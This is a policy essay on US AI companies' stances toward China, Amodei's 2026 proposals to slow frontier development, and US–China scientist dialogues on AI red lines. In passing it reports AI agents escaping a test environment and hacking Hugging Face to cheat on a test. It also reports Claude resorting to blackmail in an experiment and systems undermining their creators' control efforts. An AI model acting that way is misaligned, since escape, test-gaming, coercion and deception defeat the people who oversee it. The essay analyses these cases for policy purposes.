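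Amodei explained how chip controls and safety rules fit together in an early 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider for the newsletter and podcast *ChinaTalk*. Opponents of American AI laws had argued that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". He proposed using chip controls to create a buffer over China and regulating at home within it. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months of that lead making its systems safe. He offered these numbers only as an illustration, but they would leave a lead of 18 months, more than twice the whole American lead today, so by that standard the United States has no buffer yet.

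He was doubtful about cooperation with China but thought "we should try". He thought treaties might make things 10% safer, and he wanted to get that 10%. He had heard that American officials who raised AI safety with China found little interest. He thought only very strong evidence of danger would persuade two rival powers to pause, and he told people who wanted a pause that producing this evidence should be their first task.

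In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei said of talks with China that he was "supportive of this dialog, but not especially optimistic". He saw some hope for a narrow measure, similar to cooperation on nuclear safety, against AI systems that act on their own against human interests. When asked what Anthropic had proposed for the White House's action plan, he listed six things, which did not include talks with China: chip controls, testing for national security risks, help against industrial espionage, faster approval of medical advances, more electricity, and measurement of AI's economic effects.

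They were also missing from Clark's testimony to the House committee on China that June (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025). He said that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient", because companies also had to get safety right. He asked for stronger export controls, more federal capacity to test models, and wider government use of AI.

Clark supported this with Anthropic's own tests of DeepSeek's models. In one, testers asked each model to speed up the training of another AI model. DeepSeek's latest achieved a median speed-up of 8.5%, compared with 200% for Claude Opus 4 and 400% for an experienced engineer. In another, they asked the models 24 worrying questions about biological weapons. DeepSeek's refused to answer four, and two Claude models refused 12 and 13. Clark also described the experiment in which Claude resorted to blackmail, and said of this kind of risk that "we can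 manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". He used this as a reason for America to win, but it could also be a reason to share safety methods with Chinese developers. Amodei had told *ChinaTalk* he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's.

### *Policy on the AI Exponential*

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted binding rules. It had previously asked mainly for transparency, arguing that nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear and that a law written too early might test for the wrong things. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that this had changed, mainly because of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview.

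Amodei modelled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would have to test any AI model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. It would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and to protect companies against political favouritism. Developers would also have to guard their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly. He thought stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than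 aircraft.

The essay's geopolitics section restated the entente strategy in more detail. Coalition members would share chips, adopt compatible safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI, and cooperate in handling economic disruption. Amodei supported two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step towards tighter controls. He hoped the whole world would eventually join the coalition, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression.

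Under that condition, China would have to stop using AI to repress its citizens before it could join Amodei's coalition, which is far more than a safety agreement would need to require. OpenAI's proposal a month earlier would have let China join the global body without first changing how it governs. Amodei also made no proposal for talks with countries outside the coalition, although Trump and Xi had agreed to resume talks only weeks earlier. He did call for coordination with China on safety that September, when he argued for a slowdown.

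### Microsoft, Google, Meta and xAI

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified alongside Altman in May 2025. He worried most about Chinese exports. In *Winning the AI race*, he recalled how Huawei, with government subsidies, had come to supply the telephone networks of many developing countries, and he thought Beijing was preparing to do the same with AI. He told the senators that the race would depend most on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. He therefore asked for faster permits for data centres, a better electrical grid, training for workers, and fewer limits on selling American chips to friendly countries, but did not raise talks with China.

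*American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compares what the companies sent the White House in March 2025. Google asked the administration to engage with other governments on AI legislation, partly to resist laws that would force companies to reveal trade secrets. It wanted an international norm that only a company's home government could evaluate its models in depth. This would protect Google's secrets, but it would also rule out an agreement that let American and Chinese inspectors examine each other's models.

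Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has been much more open to international oversight. In October 2023 he told *The Guardian* that governments should begin with a scientific body like the UN's climate panel, and might eventually need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to audit AI.

In January 2025, Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. He bought a full-page newspaper advertisement that month to tell Trump that "America must win the AI war", and joined Meta later that year. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued against restricting open models in July 2024 because he thought that closing them would not keep them from China and would mainly put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. Musk, the founder of xAI, backed a slower pace in September 2026.

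| Company and date | Threat named | Main requests | Talks with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2024 | Authoritarian states overtake the US | Security, data centres, export rules, global norms | Supported |
| OpenAI, March–May 2025 | Chinese Communist Party leads by 2030 | Override state laws, use copyrighted data, build faster | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Risks that cross borders | Required government testing, a global body | Supported, with China as a member |
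| Anthropic, February–March 2025 | Authoritarian military dominance, unsafe AI | Tighter chip controls, testing, more power | Supported with doubts in interviews, absent from its requests |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Powerful AI under Chinese control | Tighter chip controls, federal testing | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Authoritarian military power, catastrophic misuse, loss of control | Mandatory testing, power to block releases, coalition | Not mentioned |
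| Microsoft, May 2025 | Chinese AI spreads abroad first | Faster permits, fewer caps on chip exports | Not mentioned |
| Google, March 2025 | National security risks | Override state laws, lighter chip rules | General engagement with other governments |

### The same threat, opposite requests

The companies disagreed most over the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to stop China from getting chips through other countries. The rule let fewer than 20 countries import American AI chips without a cap and limited imports by most others. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on those others. It also wanted to stop sales to China of the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries in the top group. Google disliked the whole rule, saying it placed a disproportionate burden on American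 cloud companies.

Anthropic and Microsoft both based their positions on China. Anthropic feared that chips sold to third countries would end up in China, and Clark later pointed to a $390 million case of suspected diversion through Singapore. Smith feared that countries unable to rely on American supplies would buy from China instead. Both risks are real, but Smith's depends on China having enough chips to sell. In December 2025 Chhabra told the Senate that manufacturers were probably making about 100 times as many American-designed chips as Chinese-designed ones, so a country that ran into an American cap could not have bought many Chinese chips instead. Microsoft was also building AI infrastructure in more than 40 countries and stood to gain from looser caps. The Standard's *AI execs say US must increase exports improve infrastructure to beat China* described the industry as seizing on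 worries about DeepSeek and Huawei to lobby for looser rules.

All four companies wanted faster construction of data centres or the power supply they need. Anthropic estimated that the industry would need 50 gigawatts of new capacity by 2027. OpenAI proposed exemptions from environmental review and a National Transmission Highway Act for power lines, and Smith said that the country would need half a million new electricians within a decade. Building faster lengthens the American lead, but it also means that dangerous systems arrive sooner. Amodei acknowledged in the *ChinaTalk* interview that the more the United States accelerates, "the less time you have to be careful". He preferred chip controls because they don't have this drawback.

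OpenAI cited China as a reason to oppose state regulation of AI. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures and said that such laws helped China, because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. He proposed to the White House that the federal government override state rules on the security of frontier models, which would require an act of Congress. In exchange, companies could work with federal testers on a "purely voluntary" basis. Google also wanted state laws overridden, but would accept federal regulation of specific uses of AI.

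Anthropic helped to pass transparency laws in California and New York in 2025 and supported another in Illinois in 2026. At the June 2025 hearing, a congressman asked Clark about a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. According to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), Clark neither endorsed nor rejected it. He asked for a federal framework and gave a reason that someone who cares only about winning could accept. He warned that an accident without such a framework would lead to "extreme overregulation" that could damage the industry.

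OpenAI's request on copyright relied even more heavily on competition with China. The American doctrine of fair use allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, and authors and publishers were suing OpenAI over whether it covers training AI models. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". But American companies could still pay for licences, and he didn't estimate what that would cost or how much it would reduce the American lead. Google asked for exemptions for publicly available information, and Smith asked the government to release more of its own data.

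OpenAI's position has changed most on mandatory testing. A year after Altman's "disastrous" remark, Lehane wanted the government to require tests of the most advanced models. The two statements don't flatly contradict each other, because tests can be mandatory without giving anyone the power to stop a release. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would give the government that power.

The worry about China is a fairly weak objection to testing. If every new American model had to wait a month for testing while developers kept working on the next one, each release would come out a month later than it otherwise would have. The public lead would therefore shrink by one month in total, however many models the companies released. That matters when the lead is seven or eight months, but it is hardly disastrous. The lead would shrink much more if testers often blocked models or if developers had to stop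 work while they waited.

### Essays and testimony

Altman and Amodei both said in public that talks with China were worth having, but their companies then left talks out of their requests to Washington. The setting explains some of this, since witnesses tend to answer the questions that politicians ask. The title of Clark's hearing included "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", and the White House had asked for ideas on a plan to maintain American dominance.

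After the hearing, Representative Seth Moulton asked Clark which international norms on military AI were essential and how the United States could establish them. That September, Clark replied in *Questions for the Record* (2025) that people should stay involved in high-risk decisions. To establish such norms, he first recommended strengthening export controls, which he said would preserve America's "bargaining position". He also recommended using AI more in national security and giving CAISI a permanent legal basis. He did not suggest talks with Beijing. Elsewhere in his answers, he supported more money for the agency that enforces export controls, partly so that it could "verify future agreements", but he did not say what these would cover or who would sign them.

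That December, Chhabra's testimony departed further from what Amodei had said. He told senators that the Chinese Communist Party does not seek "coexistence" with the United States and wants to control the most critical technologies. He was talking about trade and supply chains, so his view might still allow a narrow agreement on AI safety, but he did not propose one. He also said that the United States and its allies should keep "as large of a lead as possible". Amodei had argued for chip controls on the grounds that they would let the United States give up part of its lead to make AI safer, but Chhabra's testimony alone would have given senators little reason to do that.

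## The plan to slow down in three steps

Nine months after Chhabra told senators that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders would confirm this. He proposed three steps: every frontier company would let outside evaluators work on its premises, companies in democracies would agree on common limits, and democratic governments would try to get authoritarian governments to join.

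Amodei's position changed less between January and September than Puel (2026) suggests in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. Puel introduced a French translation of the essay as a change of course, since Amodei had thought in January that slowing down was essentially impossible while autocracies carried on. But in January he already hoped to use a lead over China to moderate the pace slightly. In September he wanted to begin slowing down at once, with whatever lead the United States had.

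### What led up to the essay

Concern had been growing inside the companies since early summer. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, published a paper on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei later cited to support his claim that the process was starting at the company. Early in June, Anthropic called on developers to slow or suspend their work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

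In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter about automated AI research. IFP, a Washington think tank, breaks it into three claims: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and having the option to pace it is a good way to deal with those risks. The signers asked the US government to build that option through international coordination. People could sign without wanting to slow down yet, which is probably part of why so many did.

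That month OpenAI also disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken out of their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The agents were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test. In late July Altman said developers might need to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up.

Then on 8 September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quoted a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a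 plan for aligning superintelligence.

Amodei's essay appeared four days later. He said recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident had changed his mind. He accepted that the incident had done little damage, but he feared that in six to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers and linking them into a network. He thought every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

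He had seen little point in a pause when people first proposed one in 2023, because he thought models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. Studying their alignment then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from. If slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models became critically dangerous, he wrote, researchers could greatly reduce the risk. One test of his plan is therefore whether it could gain that much time.

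### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors. It would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access employees have. According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), this included desks, access badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. By November Anthropic had begun working with some outside evaluators.

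Evaluators make it possible to tell whether a company that promised to slow down has done so, though they don't slow anyone down by themselves. Amodei called admitting them the key step for verification for this reason. How well this works depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators, and on whether they can publish findings that embarrass the company. Amodei wanted governments to require all frontier companies to admit evaluators, which would help with companies that don't volunteer.

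The other leaders responded within hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work, and pointed to Google DeepMind's recent proposal for an industry-wide standards body. Only Altman made a commitment in his reply, saying that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He had just told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Mok thought the leaders' concern was probably real but warned that their financial and political interests also shaped what they said.

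The federal government took up part of the first step on 29 September, when AI companies joined Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (The administration calls all AI "super intelligence", the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* that November.) Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedding evaluators across the industry. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later. Auditors may see less than evaluators who work at the company every day, and none of these deadlines limits how fast a company can develop AI.

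### Limits agreed among democracies

In the second step, frontier companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Joe Benton, who had just left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers felt their companies were trapped, because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped, and they risked taking part in enormous harm if they continued. An agreement that covered every leading company would remove the risk of being replaced, at least within the democracies.

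Such an agreement could be illegal in the United States, because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors and a deal to improve products more slowly could resemble a cartel. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development amid fears* (2026), Amodei thought the companies would probably need targeted exemptions. The step therefore depends on the US government, and Trump has rejected calls for a pause.

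Exemptions also carry a risk, because leading companies that set the limits themselves could choose ones that hurt smaller competitors more. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. These concerns are a good argument for having a government set the limits, but they don't show that limits are a bad idea.

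China limits how far the second step can go. Amodei wrote that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian states, chiefly China. He asked for tighter controls on chips and distillation to protect that lead. He also asked for measures against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Suppose American companies would reach a critically dangerous level of capability in month 12 and Chinese developers in month 20. If the United States refuses to arrive second, its companies can delay by at most eight months. An 18-month delay would take them to month 30, so something would have to set Chinese developers back by at least ten months. The second step alone therefore can't produce the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, unless the American lead is much longer than independent estimates suggest.

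### Draft laws and a six-week delay

In Part 2 of the essay, published in November 2026, Amodei turned from voluntary coordination to legislation. He outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. It would also cap how fast AI could take over building its successors, and slow frontier AI development more generally. Legislation would partly avoid the antitrust problem, because companies bound by the same legal limits wouldn't need to make a deal with one another. It would also address some of Karpf's worry about self-policing, though companies would still lobby over the law's contents.

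Without waiting for a law, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

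A six-week delay is a real disadvantage for Anthropic with rivals that close behind, but it is much shorter than the one or two years that Amodei thinks researchers could use. It gives the world even less time if OpenAI or Google reaches the same capabilities in the meantime.

The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build later ones, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. If a new generation takes six months to build, an extra two weeks adds about 8%. If AI speeds up the work until a generation takes only two weeks, the same wait doubles the time. The rule therefore slows development only a little now and would slow it most during the runaway self-improvement that Amodei fears. The effect would be smaller in practice because developers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

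### Coordination with China

The third step is up to governments, and it commits no one to anything. In September Amodei wanted the United States and other democracies to work with authoritarian states as far as possible, but warned that compliance would be hard to verify. According to ABC News, the purpose was to keep companies in China and elsewhere from speeding up while American companies held back. Anthropic can let evaluators into its offices, but it can't negotiate with the Chinese government, so its main contribution would be to persuade the US government to try.

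In Part 2 he restated the third step as pursuing coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". His September essay had also included the controls, but his opening summary of the step had not mentioned them. In Part 2 he also welcomed the incident hotline that the two governments had set up in September.

Amodei is not necessarily contradicting himself by asking for both coordination and chip controls. Two rivals can agree to test their models for the same dangers while one refuses to sell the other chips. The combination is harder to defend if coordination means both countries slow down. China would then accept a further limit on its progress, beyond the one chip controls already impose, and the United States would offer only its own restraint in return. A government that feared losing control of AI might accept those terms. Stan quoted a Chinese policy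 observer, Xiang Ligang, who objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

### The pause Amodei would accept

On 6 December 2026, about a week after Part 2 appeared, Amodei discussed a pause in a post on X. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, wrote that he supported a pause only if it included a verifiable global freeze with China. "If there was a truly global, verifiable pause that included China, then yes", Amodei wrote. He thought the chances were very low, especially of keeping a pause in place for long, "but we should try" (*Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, The News International, 2026).

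In November Amodei had called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" fits the December post well enough, since someone can think a pause very unlikely and still want to attempt it. "Undesirable" is harder to reconcile with the post. He had given three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build AI safely. A verified pause that included China would deal with the first reason. But it would delay the benefits as much as any other pause, and it would be just as unnecessary if companies can already build AI safely.

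The most charitable reading is that in November he meant the pauses he considered realistic, in which China keeps going. He may also think safer AI is worth a delay in the benefits, as his September argument about an extra year or two implies. In either case, his objection to a pause rests mostly on fear of China. He had told *ChinaTalk* in early 2025 that the United States should try for treaties even though he doubted they would achieve much, so the December post was closer to his older view than the headlines suggested.

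Amodei thought another outcome was more realistic than a pause. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), democracies would slow down under new controls, including security and export measures that also held China back, and China would limit its development because AI threatens the Chinese Communist Party. AsiaOne reported his estimate that a global pause would gain at least an extra year or two, but EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reported that the broader measures would gain one or two years in an optimistic scenario.

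Amodei's prediction that China will restrain itself is a bigger change in his position than his conditional support for a pause. In January he expected autocracies to continue if democracies stopped. If the Chinese Communist Party now has its own reasons to slow down, it also has a reason to want the United States to do the same, and agreements usually start that way. Amodei could reply that Beijing might slow down at home and still refuse to admit inspectors or to sign anything that would hold it in second place. That would explain why he thinks a verified pause is so unlikely. But the main obstacles would then be verification and China's relative position, and negotiators can work on both.

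### Whether China can come last

Amodei says the steps don't have to happen strictly in order, but there are good reasons to start at home. American companies can admit evaluators without anyone's permission, while talks with Beijing could take years or fail. A country that can't check its own companies also can't promise another country that they will slow down. Experience with embedded evaluators would make such a promise more credible, although Beijing would hardly rely on evaluators chosen by Anthropic. If the first two steps had to wait for the third, any company that wanted to avoid slowing down could blame China.

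The second step uses up the lead before the third begins, though the lead is most useful in bargaining while it is still intact. By the third step, China might find equal limits easier to accept, because it would no longer be agreeing to stay far behind. But the US would have less to offer in return, and it might be close to abandoning the slowdown.

Preparation also takes time. Each government would need ways to detect a secret training run and to judge whether an automated research system had crossed an agreed limit. IFP recommends that Washington use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to develop joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on technical methods of verification. Neither country has to slow down before this work begins. If the work starts only after the companies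 have used up most of the lead, the methods may not be ready when the governments need them.

Leaving China until the last step makes a small slowdown workable, but it postpones the step that a large slowdown depends on. The obvious remedy is to work on all three steps at once. Amodei's plan permits this, so the remedy would differ from his plan in how hard people pushed on each step. So far Anthropic has let in evaluators, delayed a model and outlined a law. The third step depends on governments, and Anthropic's arguments are unlikely to hurry them, since Amodei has told them that the chance of a pause is very low.

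### Slowing down without China

Amodei opposes a unilateral pause, but his second step is a time-limited unilateral slowdown. The United States and its allies would go slower as long as they could stay ahead, with or without an agreement with China. People who want the United States to slow down alone therefore disagree with him mainly about how far the slowdown can go.

The case for going further begins with the argument that if the most capable models are American, the first system able to escape human control will probably be American too. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without any Chinese developer's involvement. Slowing the leaders postpones the first dangerous system even if nobody else slows down, though only until the followers catch up.

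Chinese developers might also slow down somewhat. They have stayed close partly by distilling American models, so if American companies stopped producing stronger ones, Chinese developers would eventually have less to copy, and a six-month pause would shorten the American lead by less than six months. The effect would probably come late, though, because they could keep learning from existing American models for most of the pause.

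Amodei's prediction about the Chinese Communist Party also supports this case. If Beijing would limit AI out of fear for its own power, the United States can expect some Chinese restraint even without a signed agreement. It could slow down for a few months, watch what China does, and speed up again if Chinese developers kept racing. This is less risky than a permanent halt, but it assumes that American intelligence agencies could see what Chinese laboratories were doing with unreleased models.

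The main objection is that a long unilateral slowdown only changes which country builds the dangerous system first. If China builds it in month 20 while American companies are still waiting until month 30 or later, the world has gained eight months and then faces the same system under Chinese control, possibly with weaker safeguards. People who think almost any such system would escape human control may still accept this for the extra eight months, but those who think careful developers have a good chance of controlling it will want those developers to build it first.

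The objection is weak against a slowdown of a few months. By Amodei's own estimate of the lead, American companies could slow down by more than six weeks and still be ahead of China. Each company is kept from slowing down mainly by competition from the American company a few months behind it, and Congress could address that without China's agreement.

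## Unofficial talks among scientists and companies

Amodei's third step depends on governments, but they could draw on earlier unofficial work. When he proposed it in September 2026, American and Chinese scientists had been drafting possible terms for cooperation on AI safety for almost three years. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had taken part in some of the talks.

### How Track II works

Think tanks, universities and small nonprofits convene most Track II meetings. They invite scientists, retired officials and generals, and sometimes company staff, all of whom speak for themselves. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expected Chinese participants to have closer government ties on average than Americans, which could limit what they say and change how others interpret it.

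Most of what happens at these meetings stays private. Guest and colleagues recommended that participants not reveal who said what, and that organisers consider hiding some of the guest list. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology who attended several AI dialogues in China in the summer of 2026, said people can be more candid when they don't have to reach a consensus that will become public (NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026)). But if each country neglects safety because it assumes the other does, talks that nobody hears about can't correct that assumption. Guest and colleagues therefore suggested publishing a summary afterwards, so that people in each country would know that the other's experts are also worried.

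Officials sometimes use Track II meetings to test proposals. China cut off direct military talks with the United States in 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told NPR that the administration used Track II meetings to try out ideas about who might attend resumed talks and what they might discuss. Officials then took the results into formal negotiations, and the two presidents agreed to restart the talks in 2023. Beran's account is good evidence that the method can work, because she was on the government's side of the exchange and could describe each step.

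In 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said that years of quiet Track II dialogue had made this agreement possible. He took part in such dialogues himself, and it is hard to know whether the governments would have agreed without them.

In Beran's case, the White House already wanted to restart the talks and was looking for a way. Scientists who propose limits that no official has asked for have a harder job. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank that runs its own Track II talks, told NPR that such talks need some government support on both sides. He said they can buy time and prepare the ground but can't replace political leadership.

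### The red lines: Oxford and Beijing

The most detailed proposals have come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which has held five meetings so far. Four scientists started it: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, organises the meetings. Its leader is Fynn Heide, who co-wrote the guide.

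They first met near Oxford in October 2023, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. The 19 signatories wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres, and require independent audits of frontier developers (CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023)). They also wanted developers to immediately shut down any model that crossed a red line, along with every copy of it, but they did not yet say what the red lines should be. Shutting down every copy would hardly be possible if thousands of people had already downloaded the model.

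They did so in Beijing in March 2024. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself, or create a new system of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention;
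- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

Some of these lines limit what a system can do, and others limit what it actually does. A tester can check before release whether a model is able to carry out a cyberattack. Showing that a model will never seek power is much harder, because it may behave well throughout the test.

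Frontier models have probably already crossed the line on cyberattacks, or come very close, because the line covers the ability to carry out an attack as well as the attack itself. American models showed much of that ability in the simulated network attack and the Hugging Face incident.

The red line on self-improvement allows AI systems to do most of the work of building new models, at any speed, as long as people approve each model and help to build it. The red lines would therefore not slow recursive self-improvement much, although they might stop it from continuing without any human involvement.

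To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted each country to register its largest models and training runs, and developers to prove that their systems would not cross a line. A country's access to global markets would depend on whether its rules passed an international audit. This would put pressure on companies that sell abroad, but very little on a secret military programme.

The Beijing signatories included Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Nobody from an American frontier company signed. On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The release did not name the officials or mention anything they had agreed to do.

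Two months later, when the scientists' draft was already available, the American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI. The Carnegie Endowment judged that the talks made no meaningful progress.

### Venice and the safety assurance framework

In Venice in September 2024, the group worked on how to tell when a model was getting close to a red line. They proposed a safety assurance framework that would add an early-warning threshold before each line. Gardels printed the framework in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

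The threshold for biological weapons, for example, might be solving virus laboratory problems as well as someone with a doctorate. A model below this threshold would need only limited testing. Once a model crossed it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the model is very unlikely to cause harm. Engineers in other dangerous industries already write safety cases. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Auditors would get access to the company's staff, systems and records. After release, automatic checks would test whether the safety case's assumptions still held, and would shut the model down if someone used it outside the conditions it was built for.

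If that example were the threshold, leading developers would have to write safety cases now. At the group's 2026 meeting, the signatories wrote that frontier systems outperform experts with doctorates at laboratory troubleshooting.

The law that Amodei proposed in June 2026 is similar in that it includes outside testing and a government power to block releases. But the Venice framework could also stop a developer from training a model further, which matters if developers can use a dangerous model internally to build the next one. Governments would also recognise one another's frameworks, and a new international body would make sure that each country adopted a minimum set of measures, including registration of models. At first each government would enforce the rules at home, so Washington would have to rely largely on what Chinese regulators reported. The signatories wanted new funds for safety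 research and for research into how countries could check one another's claims, eventually growing to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development.

Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed in Venice, as did former Irish president Mary Robinson and former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also include Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist.

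Amodei published the entente strategy the following month. Bowman's signature did not commit Anthropic to anything, but it meant that at least one of its researchers had endorsed a fairly detailed plan for international cooperation. Six months after Bowman signed, the company sent the White House a list of requests that did not include talks with China.

In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers quoted Zhang, one of the four founders, as saying that many governments, including China's, had used the group's statements as a reference in making policy. His remark is the most direct evidence of official uptake, but it is fairly weak. Although he is well placed to know about China, he was praising his own project and didn't point to a particular law or regulation.

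### Shanghai and London

In Beijing the scientists had wanted to forbid AI systems that could deceive the people in charge of them. When the group met in Shanghai in July 2025, they wrote that some systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. They asked governments to require safety tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and called for red lines that countries could verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards. They also wanted more research on systems safe by design. Bowman signed again, as did Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun. The scientists took their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, as they had in Beijing.

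The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, was about terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the meeting's full statement. The signatories, who included all four founders, expected people with minimal resources to gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities within a year. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate against this.

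The signatories proposed that dangerous hacking abilities in a model should trigger testing and a delayed release, under a legal compact as well as voluntary promises. Developers would give trusted defenders early access to such models so they could repair flaws first. For biology, the signatories wanted tiered oversight, like laboratory safety levels, and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

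Anthropic began giving early access to Claude Mythos Preview that same month but left out China, Laurie Chen reported in May.

Governments would probably find it easier to agree on the London subject than on the Shanghai one. Neither country wants terrorists to have these weapons, and neither would have to limit its own ambitions. But such an agreement would do little to slow the race between them, except where testing delayed a dangerous model.

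The English and Chinese texts differ slightly on what states should promise. In the English text, the signatories ask states to "commit to prevention efforts", and in the Chinese text they ask states to commit to working together on prevention. Negotiators would have to resolve this difference, though scientists can accept it.

### How far companies have taken part

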